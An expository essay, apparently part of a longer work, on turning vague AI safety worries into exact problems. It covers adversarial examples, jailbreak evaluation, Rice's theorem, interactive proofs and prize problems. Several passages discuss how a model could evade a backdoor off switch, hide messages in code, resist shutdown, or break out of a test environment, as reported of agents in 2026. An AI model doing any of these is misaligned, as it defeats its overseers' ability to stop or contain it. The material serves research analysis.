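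## How can a precise problem lose the safety concern behind it?

ARC's contest had an exact score, but in Phase 1 entrants improved it mostly by sampling more cleverly, which was not the skill ARC wanted to develop. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied the general difficulty in the 1940s. He called replacing a vague concept with a more exact one *explication*, and he proposed four tests for the replacement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating laws and deriving results) and simple. All four tests can be met to different degrees, and simplicity is used only to choose between candidates that do equally well on the others.

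Carnap was willing to let an exact concept differ a lot from the everyday concept it replaced. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, and zoologists left them out because the narrower concept was more useful in biology. This did no harm, since the zoologists wanted to describe animals and didn't need to preserve the word's old meaning. Someone who formalizes a worry about AI has less freedom, because the cases that the exact version leaves out may be the dangerous ones.

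Making a concept more exact can easily make it less similar to the original. People apply a word like "harmful" case by case, using whatever they know about the situation. An exact definition has to settle every case in advance, and a rule short enough to prove theorems about will settle some of them wrongly. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication therefore changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from vague language, so replacing the old wording loses nothing of value. That may be a good answer for philosophical puzzles, but a deceptive AI system would be just as dangerous after someone reworded the problem.

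Carnap also recommended first using examples to clarify which sense of the old concept is meant. His own work shows why. When scientists say that evidence "confirms" a theory, they can mean either that the theory is probably true given the evidence or that the evidence made it more probable. Evidence that raises a theory's probability from 1% to 10% confirms it only in the second sense. Combining plausible principles about both senses can lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. A worry about AI can be ambiguous in the same way, as was the best-studied formal problem in AI security.

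### Small changes to images

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and others found that they could take an image that a neural network classified correctly, change its pixels so slightly that a person saw no difference, and get a different label. Researchers soon had a standard formal version of this. An image x is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, y is its correct label, and f is the classifier. The attacker adds a list of changes δ, whose size is its *Lp norm*:

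‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 2, this is ordinary distance. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single number, and researchers write p = 0 for how many numbers changed. The game has three steps.

1. Chance draws an image x and its label y from the data.
2. The attacker, who usually knows everything about f, chooses a δ whose norm is at most ε.
3. The attacker wins if f(x + δ) differs from y.

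The defender wants a classifier for which the attacker rarely wins. A common limit is ε = 8/255 with p = ∞, which lets the attacker change each number in the image by up to about 3% of its range. The guarantee is for the worst allowed change to each image, averaged over images.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty recent papers used this problem's rules, and they took this as a sign that measurable rules make follow-up work easy. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped introduce the metric. He and his colleagues had meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and they hoped its solution would carry over to other problems.

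The norm limit also removed the need for a human judge. If the change to an image is small enough, researchers can assume that the label stays the same, so a computer can grade the altered images. An attacker who may change an image in any way could change what it shows, so a person would have to look at the result and label it again.

Evaluation turned out to be harder than Goodfellow had hoped. Finding the worst δ is NP-hard in general, so researchers run an approximate attack and report how often it fails, but a better attack may succeed where that one failed. By 2018, three papers by other researchers had shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

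Lp norms are also poor measures of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, but for most images it counts as a large change under all of these norms. The L2 norm can also assign almost the same size to a faint haze over the whole picture and a single bright dot. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which consists of 3,072 numbers, changing every number by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, while turning one black pixel white gives √3, or about 1.73.

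### Would an attacker follow these rules?

Many of these papers presented their work as a matter of security. Gilmer and colleagues therefore looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need a change that people could not detect, and they didn't find a convincing one. The attackers they could imagine, several of whom already existed, had more freedom:

| Attacker's aim | What limits the attacker |
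|---|---|
| Stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector | Viewers must still be able to enjoy the match, but they don't mind cropping |
| Get an advertisement past a spam filter | The message must contain the advertisement, but the spammer can write it from scratch |
| Get past face recognition while guards watch | The disguise must not look suspicious |
| Unlock a stolen phone by face recognition | Nothing, apart from having to build the fake face |

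The most common example in the papers was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. But an attacker who wants a crash can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over.

An attacker can also succeed by submitting unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. Many proposed defences made this easier because they increased the error rate on those images. Suppose a defence reduces the attacker's success rate under the formal rules from 90% to 50% but raises the error rate on unaltered images from 5% to 10%. It is a big improvement by the standard measure, but it doubles the success rate of an attacker who submits unaltered images.

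Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then known for images of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it within its limit, an L∞ distance of 0.3. They ignored the limit and altered only the background, so that people could still read every digit, and the classifier failed on all the images. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, after a median of six attempts. The defence solved something close to the formal problem, but it didn't give the classifier the more general ability that the problem was supposed to represent.

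Unlike his co-authors, Goodfellow thought research on small changes could be useful basic science if it revealed something fundamental about neural networks, and that it might help security later. He also rejected their view that a classifier with more errors overall should be easier to attack. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, and a simple method can find them even when they make up a tiny share of all possible images. How much accuracy to give up for robustness depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

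*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives another reason to study the problem that doesn't involve attackers. Even when a model is more accurate than people on ordinary inputs, small changes to those inputs can reduce it to random guessing, which suggests that it makes decisions very differently from people. So, just as "confirm" had two senses, the one formal problem had two concerns behind it: that criminals would exploit the errors, and that networks process inputs differently from people.

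### What an unsolved simple case can show

Defenders of the Lp problem often say that solving it is necessary for robustness, because a classifier that fails on tiny changes is not robust. Whether this is right depends on which concern they mean. If the concern is that a classifier should agree with people about what an image shows, then one invisible change that fools it is a counterexample. If the concern is a thief with a stolen phone, solving the Lp problem is not strictly necessary, because the owner might be safe even if the classifier has errors that no thief would bother to use.

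For the first concern, failure on the simple problem carries over to the real one, but success does not, as in the handwritten digits example. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that the Lp problem was still largely unsolved after a decade. They argue from this that researchers who can't make progress on carefully limited formal problems have little hope with broader and vaguer ones.

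If researchers can't solve a toy problem, it is reasonable to infer that they can't solve the real one either, but this isn't certain, because a toy problem can be harder in some respects. In the toy problem, the standard attacker knows every weight in the network and can try as many changes as they like. A social media company can keep its model secret and ban a user after the first forbidden upload, so it might protect its service fairly well without solving the toy problem.

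### What happened when the definitions became looser

Rando and colleagues describe how the field then moved to large language models and, in most cases, gave up the artificial limits. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. Jailbreaks are much closer to a real security concern than an invisible change to a picture of a cat, so the new problem does better on Carnap's test of similarity. But "harmful" has no formal definition, and the attacker may write anything and sometimes even retrain the model.

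Researchers still needed a way to score their experiments. At first they searched the model's answer for certain phrases. Later they asked another language model to judge whether the answer was harmful. Such judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence can also get a nearly perfect score by filtering outputs with something similar to the judge, yet be of little use where the judge is wrong. The scoring method therefore replaces the looser problem with an exact one that nobody chose for its theoretical properties.

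The defender and the attacker also both have trivial solutions. A model that refuses every request never produces anything harmful, and an attacker can ask a model to repeat a harmful passage the attacker has already written. Researchers want to exclude both solutions but have no agreed rule for doing so.

*Unlearning* shows the change most clearly. The original task was to remove the influence of one training example, so that nobody could distinguish the resulting model from one that had never seen the example. This condition is exact, and some methods meet it. With language models, the task became removing a whole subject, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping the model's knowledge of biology. No list of training examples corresponds to a subject. A model can learn much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopedia articles, so removing the influence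 of the books would not remove that knowledge.

Rando and colleagues concede that some researchers see this as progress because the field has finally turned to real security problems. They don't want that work to stop. A demonstration that a deployed model produces dangerous text can be valuable even if nobody can define "dangerous". But they want researchers to state in their papers whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to understand the underlying science. For the second purpose, they recommend formal subproblems, and they mention limiting jailbreaks to an added prefix of fixed length as one possibility.

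Limiting an attacker to certain prompts, such as those with a short added prefix, would be harder to justify than limiting an attacker to small changes to an image. A tiny change to a picture of a cat leaves "cat" as the right answer, which is why closeness to the original matters. Instructions for making a bomb are equally harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so there is no similar reason to single out a particular set of prompts. The limited problem could still serve as a simple case, because a model that fails against short prefixes also fails against an unlimited attacker.

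### A theorem about all programs

Some formal results lose the safety concern through a quantifier. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, is about what programs do rather than how their code looks. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for *every* program whether it has the property. Safety seems to be such a property, and several authors have concluded that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe.

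A short proof shows that no perfect safety checker can exist. Suppose one did. Take any harmless program Q and write a new program that runs Q and, if Q finishes, does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when Q finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to conclude that ensuring the safety of a superintelligent system is impossible. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion. It points out that engineers only need to know about the program they are building, not arbitrary programs. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though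 no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

The gap between the theorem and the conclusion is easy to see when both are written out:

- The theorem says that no single checker gives the right answer for every program.
- The conclusion needs a particular program, the AI system in question, whose safety nobody can establish.

The first statement does not imply the second. Undecidability can never be a fact about one program. If one checker always answers "safe" and another always answers "unsafe", one of them is right about any given program. The hard part is finding out which, and Rice's theorem doesn't establish how hard that is in a particular case.

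Some safe programs can't be proved safe. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and do something terrible if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel their consistency can't be proved from the axioms themselves, so the program's safety can't be either. Such a program takes some effort to construct, though, and nobody has a reason to deploy one.

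Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but draw nearly the opposite lesson, that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties. They note that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and always stops. If its input has L bits, a computer could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. The obstacle for such a network is therefore the amount of computation, and the relevant theorem is the one about NP-hardness. An agent that calls a network repeatedly may never stop, but limiting the number of steps makes its behaviour decidable again.

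Alfonseca and colleagues tried to close the gap by assuming that a superintelligent system could run any program as part of its work. CSER replied that developers could design it not to. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program step by step, but people choose what to work on for reasons, not arbitrarily.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concedes that a single fixed system can be verified and moves the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. But developers could build a system that only accepts a change together with a proof that the change is safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts this design as a sacrifice of generality, because the paper defines a general system as one capable of open-ended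 self-modification. The conclusion follows from that definition, but computability theory can't tell us whether a very capable AI system has to be "general" in this sense.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) tries another way to close the gap. It grants that people could in theory design an AI system to be safe, but estimates that only about 1% of AI researchers are safety-minded. Even if they were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. The paper treats the remaining 91% as the chance of facing an "arbitrary" AI. This argument uses "arbitrary" in two senses. In Rice's theorem it means that a checker must handle every possible program, while here it means that the builders didn't have safety in mind. A carelessly built system is still one particular system. It may be very hard to verify, especially if developers train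 a network first and test it afterwards, but this is an engineering claim that Rice's theorem doesn't support.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, apply computability theory to testing. They point out that one working exploit proves a program unsafe, but no finite list of passed tests proves it safe. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated that environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Kang and Kim conclude that only a proof can assure safety, and that even a proof moves some of the risk elsewhere instead of removing it.

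Rice's theorem is also a good answer to anyone who sells a universal checker. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that teachers ask students which current products make claims that would require deciding a property of arbitrary programs. This is a fair use of the theorem, because it rules out deciding such a property for every program.

### When the formal statement is most of the work

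Melo and colleagues also describe a system that is safe by construction. A *judge function* checks each output of a model, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless prepared answer instead. The system therefore provably never produces an output that the judge function rejects. The proof is almost trivial, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge function.

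Aaronson raises the same difficulty about much deeper theorems. When he joined OpenAI, its alignment team wanted to know whether famous results about *interactive proofs* could help a weak but trustworthy verifier get the truth from a powerful, untrusted AI. One such result, IP = PSPACE, covers every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including deciding who wins from a given position in many board games. For any of these problems, a verifier with limited time can question a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, but any prover will almost certainly fail to convince it of a false one.

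The method first turns the statement into a logical formula, then turns the formula into a claim about sums of a polynomial, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime q. In each round, the prover sends a simpler polynomial and the verifier tests it at a random point. A dishonest prover has to send a wrong polynomial at some stage. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d of the q possible points, so the wrong one passes a random test with probability at most d/q. With d = 100 and q around 10¹², that probability is at most about one in ten billion.

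All of this protection depends on the first step, because the verifier needs a formula to turn into a polynomial. Nobody has a formula for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". Aaronson suggests that writing one may be "like, 90% of the problem", though he still hopes the theorems will turn out to be useful. The debate protocols don't need a complete formula, because a person judges the last and smallest question, but they do need assumptions about human mistakes.

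Another of Aaronson's examples is a backdoor that developers could use as an emergency off switch, a secret phrase that makes the model shut down. If the backdoor is undetectable, no efficient inspection can find it, so the model can't discover the phrase by examining its own weights. "Undetectable" has an exact definition, although Aaronson says that later work found technical problems with the 2022 paper on planting such backdoors. But an off switch has to be *unremovable*. A model could get around the switch without finding the phrase, either by wrapping itself in a program that replaces anything resembling a shutdown command or by training a second model that has the same goals and no switch. Aaronson poses the definition of "unremovable" as an open problem, and suggests it might mean that a model can remove the backdoor only by giving up more of its abilities than it wants to.

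### Requiring the abstract problem to imply a concrete one

Theorists can keep a formal problem connected to its purpose by proving the connection. The reader who wanted ARC to derive its claim about real models from the no-coincidence conjecture also suggested showing that the two are equivalent. If the conjecture only implies the claim, proving the conjecture also proves the claim, but refuting the conjecture leaves the claim open. If they are equivalent, refuting the conjecture also refutes the claim.

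The discussion also produced a rough sketch of what the concrete result might be, called the *transformer performance no-coincidence conjecture*. (A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models.) It starts from a computable random process that generates text which is more predictable than uniformly random text. A transformer T has property P if its average loss, a measure of its prediction errors, is low on text from this process. The conjecture is that there is a deterministic polynomial-time verifier V such that:

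- for every T that has property P, some advice string π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of transformers T, no advice string does.

ARC cares about why a trained network predicts so well, and this is much closer to that question. The sketch also explains why V can't succeed by ignoring the advice and testing T on a few fixed inputs. Property P concerns the average, so a transformer could do badly on those inputs but well on nearly all the others, and V would wrongly reject it.

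But V can use the advice. Suppose the process runs quickly and takes its randomness from a seed. The advice could be a single seed, and V could generate the corresponding text and accept if T predicts it well. If T's average loss is below some threshold, at least one seed gives a loss below that threshold, so every transformer with property P has suitable advice. A random transformer might predict every text from the process about as badly as uniform guessing would, and then no seed would work. In any setting where 99% of random transformers are like this, the conjecture is true for a reason unrelated to explanation.

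The transformer sketch might hold for a different property or a carefully chosen distribution of transformers, but it specifies neither. It also doesn't define low loss. The circuit version defines all its main terms, but its link to neural networks is an analogy. Nobody appears to have shown that either conjecture implies the other, and a proof would first require making the transformer version as precise as the circuit version.

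### Deriving problems from a safety case

UK AISI's alignment team starts with a sketch of a safety case, looks for gaps, and tries to turn each gap into a well-defined problem in an existing field such as complexity theory or game theory. It can then fund specialists who have never worked on alignment. The team hopes each problem will stay connected to safety because it has a known place in the safety case.

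The sketch also specifies what a solver may assume. For example, AISI treats finding the inputs on which a model misbehaves as a separate problem, which it calls *eliciting bad contexts*. People who study the insides of networks can work on it without explaining everything a network does, while people who design debate protocols can assume that somebody else will solve it. According to AISI, most of its questions are independent in this way, and a theorist can understand them without knowing the whole safety case.

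A problem can have a place in the safety argument and still be imprecise. AISI says at the start of its list of open problems that many of them "are not concrete enough to work on yet". The most precise ones concern a protocol that already has a mathematical definition. One is whether prover-estimator debate could work with a prover that estimates probabilities less accurately than the completeness proof required. Other problems are to find a definition. For example, debate aims at correct answers, but the safety case is about honesty, and an honest system can still be wrong. AISI asks theorists for a formal definition of honesty, which it thinks might allow weaker assumptions.

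It also asks for a formal account of *unexploitable search*. If a developer asks an AI system for a computer program, a huge number of programs may satisfy the request. A hostile system could pick one that leaves an opening for a later attack or contains a hidden message. The developer wants the system to choose among the valid answers with "the right kind of randomness", and the open problem is to define that kind.

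A commenter on the agenda suggested a limit to this approach. Formalizing a vague notion can work if the notion is much smaller than the whole alignment problem and researchers can assume some good background conditions. But some notions expand as the model becomes more detailed. "Systematic human error" is one, because every error is systematic in a sufficiently detailed model of a person. The commenter thought that researchers can't define such notions before applying them, and would have to build them up gradually or get them from other learned systems. Irving's proposal replaces a theory of error with a number, the fraction of questions that people get wrong.

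UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the agenda into questions for particular disciplines and warns that a longer entry does not mean a more important problem. Much of the difference in detail reflects which areas AISI and its collaborators have looked at so far. A theorist who picks the most precise problem on the list may therefore be picking the one they knew best.

### How much a chain of proofs can carry

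Cryptographers have decades of experience deriving practical security claims from mathematical assumptions. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes (2007) examined several of these derivations in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* and argued that the language of theorems and proofs often made the results sound stronger than they were.

One of their cases is OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published in 1994. Cryptographers believed for seven years that its proof covered the adaptive attack, in which the adversary may ask for decryptions after seeing the challenge. In 2001, Victor Shoup found that it did not. Other cryptographers soon proved security against this attack for RSA in particular, but with a weaker numerical guarantee.

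Weak guarantees of this kind are easy to overlook. A security proof shows how to convert an attack on a scheme into an algorithm for a hard problem, and the conversion may add a lot of computation. Suppose it turns an attack of t steps into a factoring algorithm of t² steps, and factoring a number of the chosen size takes at least 2⁸⁰ steps. The proof then rules out only attacks with fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps, and an ordinary computer can perform 2⁴⁰ steps in less than an hour. The theorem is correct and its assumption may be true, but it gives a user with keys of this size almost no assurance. A useful guarantee would require much larger keys, which make the scheme slower.

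A proof that one conjecture about neural networks implies another could have the same weakness. If it turned a thousand-gate circuit into a transformer with 10³⁰ weights, it would connect the two conjectures but wouldn't cover any transformer that anyone could train. Safety cases also rely on claims that no proof covers, such as the claim that training has come close to an equilibrium. An error in one of those claims would be harder to find than the gap in OAEP, because Shoup had a written proof to check.

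## Why did some problems find no solver outside the field?

An exact problem with a clear link to safety still needs someone able and willing to solve it. Alignment researchers have offered outsiders prizes of $500 to $50,000 to work on their problems, but larger prizes did not reliably draw more entries. The ELK contest drew 197 proposals even though "knows" had no formal definition, while another group offered $50,000 for mathematical results and received one entry.

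### Two matrix problems

In May 2023, the Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions about algorithms. Readers need no knowledge of AI to understand its announcement, *Prizes for matrix completion problems*.

Both questions concern symmetric matrices, which are square tables of numbers that stay the same when rows and columns are swapped. A symmetric matrix M is *positive semidefinite* (PSD) if vᵀMv, the sum of vᵢMᵢⱼvⱼ over all i and j, is at least zero for every list of numbers v. Every table of correlations has this property, which limits the possible values of any missing entries. Suppose the correlations between A and B, between B and C, and between C and D are all 0.9. Then the correlation between A and D must be at least 0.216. If it is set to 0, no choice of the two missing correlations (A with C, and B with D) makes the table PSD.

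ARC asked:

1. Given m entries of an n-by-n matrix, including the diagonal, can an algorithm decide in time about nm whether some choice of the other entries makes the matrix PSD?
2. Given a matrix A and m positions in the product AAᵀ, can an algorithm find, in time about nm, a PSD matrix that agrees with AAᵀ at those positions?

In the second question, a suitable matrix always exists, because AAᵀ is PSD. But computing all of AAᵀ by the ordinary method takes about n³ steps, while computing only the m entries takes about nm. With n = 10,000 and m = 100,000, that is about a trillion steps compared with a billion. ARC wanted to fill in the rest of the matrix in little more time than it takes to compute the m entries.

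The test of success was largely objective. Either an algorithm or a proof that the task is hard would win, and the proof could rely on any hardness assumption in the literature. ARC expected a correct solution to be about as easy to check as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Readers soon found awkward special cases in which some diagonal entries were unknown, and ARC changed the problem statement to exclude them.

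The most demanding requirement, which was easy to miss, was that the running time could grow only with powers of log(1/ε), where ε is the small error ARC allowed in judging whether a matrix is PSD. For an ε of one in a million, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, whereas an algorithm whose running time is proportional to 1/ε would incur a factor of a million.

ARC closed the contest in December 2023 without a complete solution. *Matrix completion prize results* lists three awards of $500, to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, to Shalev Ben-David for connecting the questions with the known gamma-2 norm, and to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for arguing that the precision requirement was the obstacle. The obvious fast methods repeatedly multiply the matrix by a vector, and the number of repetitions grows as a power of 1/ε. ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it probably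 hadn't overlooked a simple solution.

By then ARC no longer expected to need one. It had been designing a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that turns an incomplete argument into a reasoned estimate. The quantity vᵀAAᵀv is a squared length, so it is never negative. Ideally, an estimator that had seen only m entries of AAᵀ would never give a negative estimate for any v, which amounts to finding a PSD completion. But Eric Neyman had proved a discouraging result about a similar requirement. Suppose an argument proves that some quantity is at least zero for every input. Unless P = PP, no fast estimator with ARC's other desired properties can always respect such a proof. (PP is a class of problems that includes all of NP, so P = PP would be even more surprising than P = NP.)

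ARC therefore planned to accept a weaker condition. If the estimator has a proof that vᵀAAᵀv is at least zero for one particular v, its estimate for that v must not be negative. The completed matrix can then change from one v to the next, and no single matrix has to be PSD.

Three weeks after the contest closed, Rico Angell, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, solved both problems in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (2024). The solutions had the weaker dependence on precision that ARC had guessed was possible. Angell had already built a fast solver for this type of optimisation problem with Andrew McCallum.

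For the first question, Angell's algorithm searches for a weighted sum of known entries that shows no completion exists. In any PSD matrix, for example, M₁₁ + M₂₂ − 2M₁₂ is at least zero, because it equals vᵀMv for v = (1, −1, 0, …, 0). If M₁₁ = M₂₂ = 1 and M₁₂ = 1.5, the sum is −1, so no completion is possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm takes time nm/ε or m/ε^1.5, whichever is smaller. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000m, which is better than ARC's target of 10,000m. With the same n and ε = 10⁻⁶, it is 10⁹m, or 100,000 times the target.

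### Progress that outsiders could not recognise

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, had a different difficulty. In 2013 it turned to technical research on an agenda called Agent Foundations, which included the problem of how an agent could trust a successor at least as capable as itself.

Suppose an agent acts only after proving that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It would have to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. This fails because, as Martin Löb showed in 1955, a proof system T that can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" can also prove φ. A system that could prove this for every φ would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then the axioms get weaker with each generation.

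This mathematics is exact, but MIRI wasn't planning to build agents that work by proving theorems. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, explains in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that logic was the main tool mathematicians had for representing claims about what programs do. One reviewer proposed adding enough axioms for the agent to trust a long but finite chain of successors. Soares replied that this helps in a sense but doesn't address the underlying problem, which was that the best models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle self-reference. So an outsider could solve the problem as written and then learn that MIRI had wanted something else.

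In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy tried to assess the agenda. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, and Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics for reviews. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy found only one outside reviewer with the right background for a paper related to the successor problem, and that reviewer thought the paper was technically impressive. Reviewers mostly found the other work nontrivial but unimpressive. Overall, the advisers thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years.

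MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering about $1.5 million a year for two years. It said it was unsure of its own judgment because so few people were qualified to assess the work.

Soares agreed with some of the criticism. He thought neither of the two papers that gave methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements was compelling alone. Their value came from the difficulty of combining them, which had led MIRI to a more general result, logical induction. One reviewer liked the general area but wrote that the researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares answered that MIRI deliberately chose questions that didn't suit the field's established methods, and that such questions were often "an awkward fit for academia".

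MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence against the research, and a mathematician who made progress on the agenda could not expect colleagues to notice.

A different MIRI project found an audience because game theorists were already studying the problem. Suppose two players in a repeated game learn each other's strategies by updating their beliefs. This works if each player starts by giving the other's actual strategy a nonzero probability, known as a *grain of truth*. But the best response to a set of beliefs tends to be more complicated than any strategy those beliefs cover. The *Annual Review 2016* of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reports that FHI associate Jan Leike and MIRI researchers Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein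 resolved this longstanding problem. They used reflective oracles, a tool for handling self-reference, to construct a large class of strategies with the required property.

### A large prize for a new theory

In September 2022, ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the *learning-theoretic agenda*, a programme led by Vanessa Kosoy. Much of the agenda uses *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of agents that use sets of probability distributions because they can't describe their environment with a single one. These agents prepare for the worst distribution in the set.

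Entrants had just over a year and could choose among eight topics, such as irreversible mistakes in reinforcement learning. Each entry needed a relevant new theorem that was hard to prove, or an unexpected new definition with "an array of natural properties". Judges would score the finalists from 0 to 4, and an entry had to earn at least 12 of 16 points. The winner might also get a research job. ALTER promised no guidance, partly to find people who could work with little.

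It received one submission, which it judged insufficient.

The topics were research directions, so entrants had to find their own problems as well as solve them. They also had to learn a theory that few people outside the group used, and they couldn't know beforehand whether the judges would think a theorem difficult enough. One reader replied to the announcement by describing themselves as far from good enough to contribute. The prize was large, but a mathematician who spent months on an entry would probably have had nothing to show colleagues if the judges rejected it.

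### The shutdown problem changes its audience

Philosophers took up another of MIRI's problems after a philosopher restated it in their terms. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong looked for a goal that would make an agent shut down when people press a button, give it no reason to cause or prevent the button being pressed, and otherwise let it do its work. The agent also had to pass this behaviour on to any agents it built.

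"Corrigibility" (2015) examines a method that adjusts an agent's rewards so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses its shutdown button. This removes the incentive to interfere with the button, but it also gives the agent no reason to keep the button working or to build successors that obey it. The paper leaves the problem open.

Elliott Thornley, then a philosopher at Oxford, addressed it to a different readership in *The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists* (2024). He proved three theorems about agents whose preferences meet conditions that look innocuous. Roughly, they suggest that:

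- an agent that prefers one state of the button to the other will often try to bring that state about;
- an agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have such a preference;
- the more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence the button.

A simple example shows the main difficulty. Suppose an agent that runs a factory prefers making 100 cars to making 90. It can't consider shutting down exactly as good as both outcomes, because then 100 cars would be exactly as good as 90. So it must consider shutting down better or worse than at least one of them, and when it faces that choice, it has a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

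The argument assumes *completeness*, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Philosophers had long doubted that people's preferences are complete. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music usually still can't choose if the law job pays a dollar more. If they had valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra dollar would have made them choose law. Thornley proposed building agents whose preferences are incomplete in this way between outcomes in which they shut down at different times. He and others later trained small simulated agents to choose among such outcomes at random.

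Decision theorists could tell which condition each proposal gave up, and they could publish a theorem about completeness whether or not it helped with AI. None of this work shows how to make an advanced AI system safe to turn off.

### A $500 bounty and a broken proof

The last case began with an interest in translation. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions using different hidden variables, or *latents*. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure of expressing its latents in terms of the other's. Christiano and colleagues' direct translator has a similar task.

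Take two long series of flips of one coin whose bias nobody knows, and call the results X and Y. The bias, Λ, is a *stochastic natural latent* with error ε if three quantities, measured in bits, are at most ε:

- I(X; Y | Λ), what one series says about the other once the bias is known;
- I(X; Λ | Y), what the first series adds about the bias once the second is known;
- I(Y; Λ | X), the same with the series exchanged.

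A *deterministic* natural latent must meet the first condition and also be nearly determined by either series alone, meaning that the remaining uncertainties, H(Λ | X) and H(Λ | Y), are each at most ε. The coin's exact bias fails the second requirement because no series of flips determines its last decimal places. Rounding the bias reduces the uncertainty, but rounding too much leaves the two series informative about each other even when the rounded bias is known.

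In April 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with a comparable error exists too. They would accept an error two or three times as large, and would use their judgment for anything much larger. Without a limit on the error, the question would be trivial, because any latent qualifies if the allowed error is large enough.

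They closed the bounty that August with a proof of their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the prize but studied the proof instead. They report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that the error in one step had no upper limit.

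Harwood and Gillen then tried to prove the conjecture themselves. They nearly finished a proof for the case in which X and Y are both fair coins, possibly correlated. In tens of hours of automated searches, they found no reliable example in which the best deterministic latent had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They had no good lead on a general proof, but in January 2026 they suggested that an automated theorem prover might find a proof in the next year or two.

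The solution took seven months and came from Lorell, one of the people who had posed the problem, with AI systems doing much of the work. Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of working with language models and published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof shows that there is always a deterministic latent with at most 1,771 times the total error of the best stochastic one. The outsiders' main contribution was to show that the problem was still open.

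### Testing the explanations

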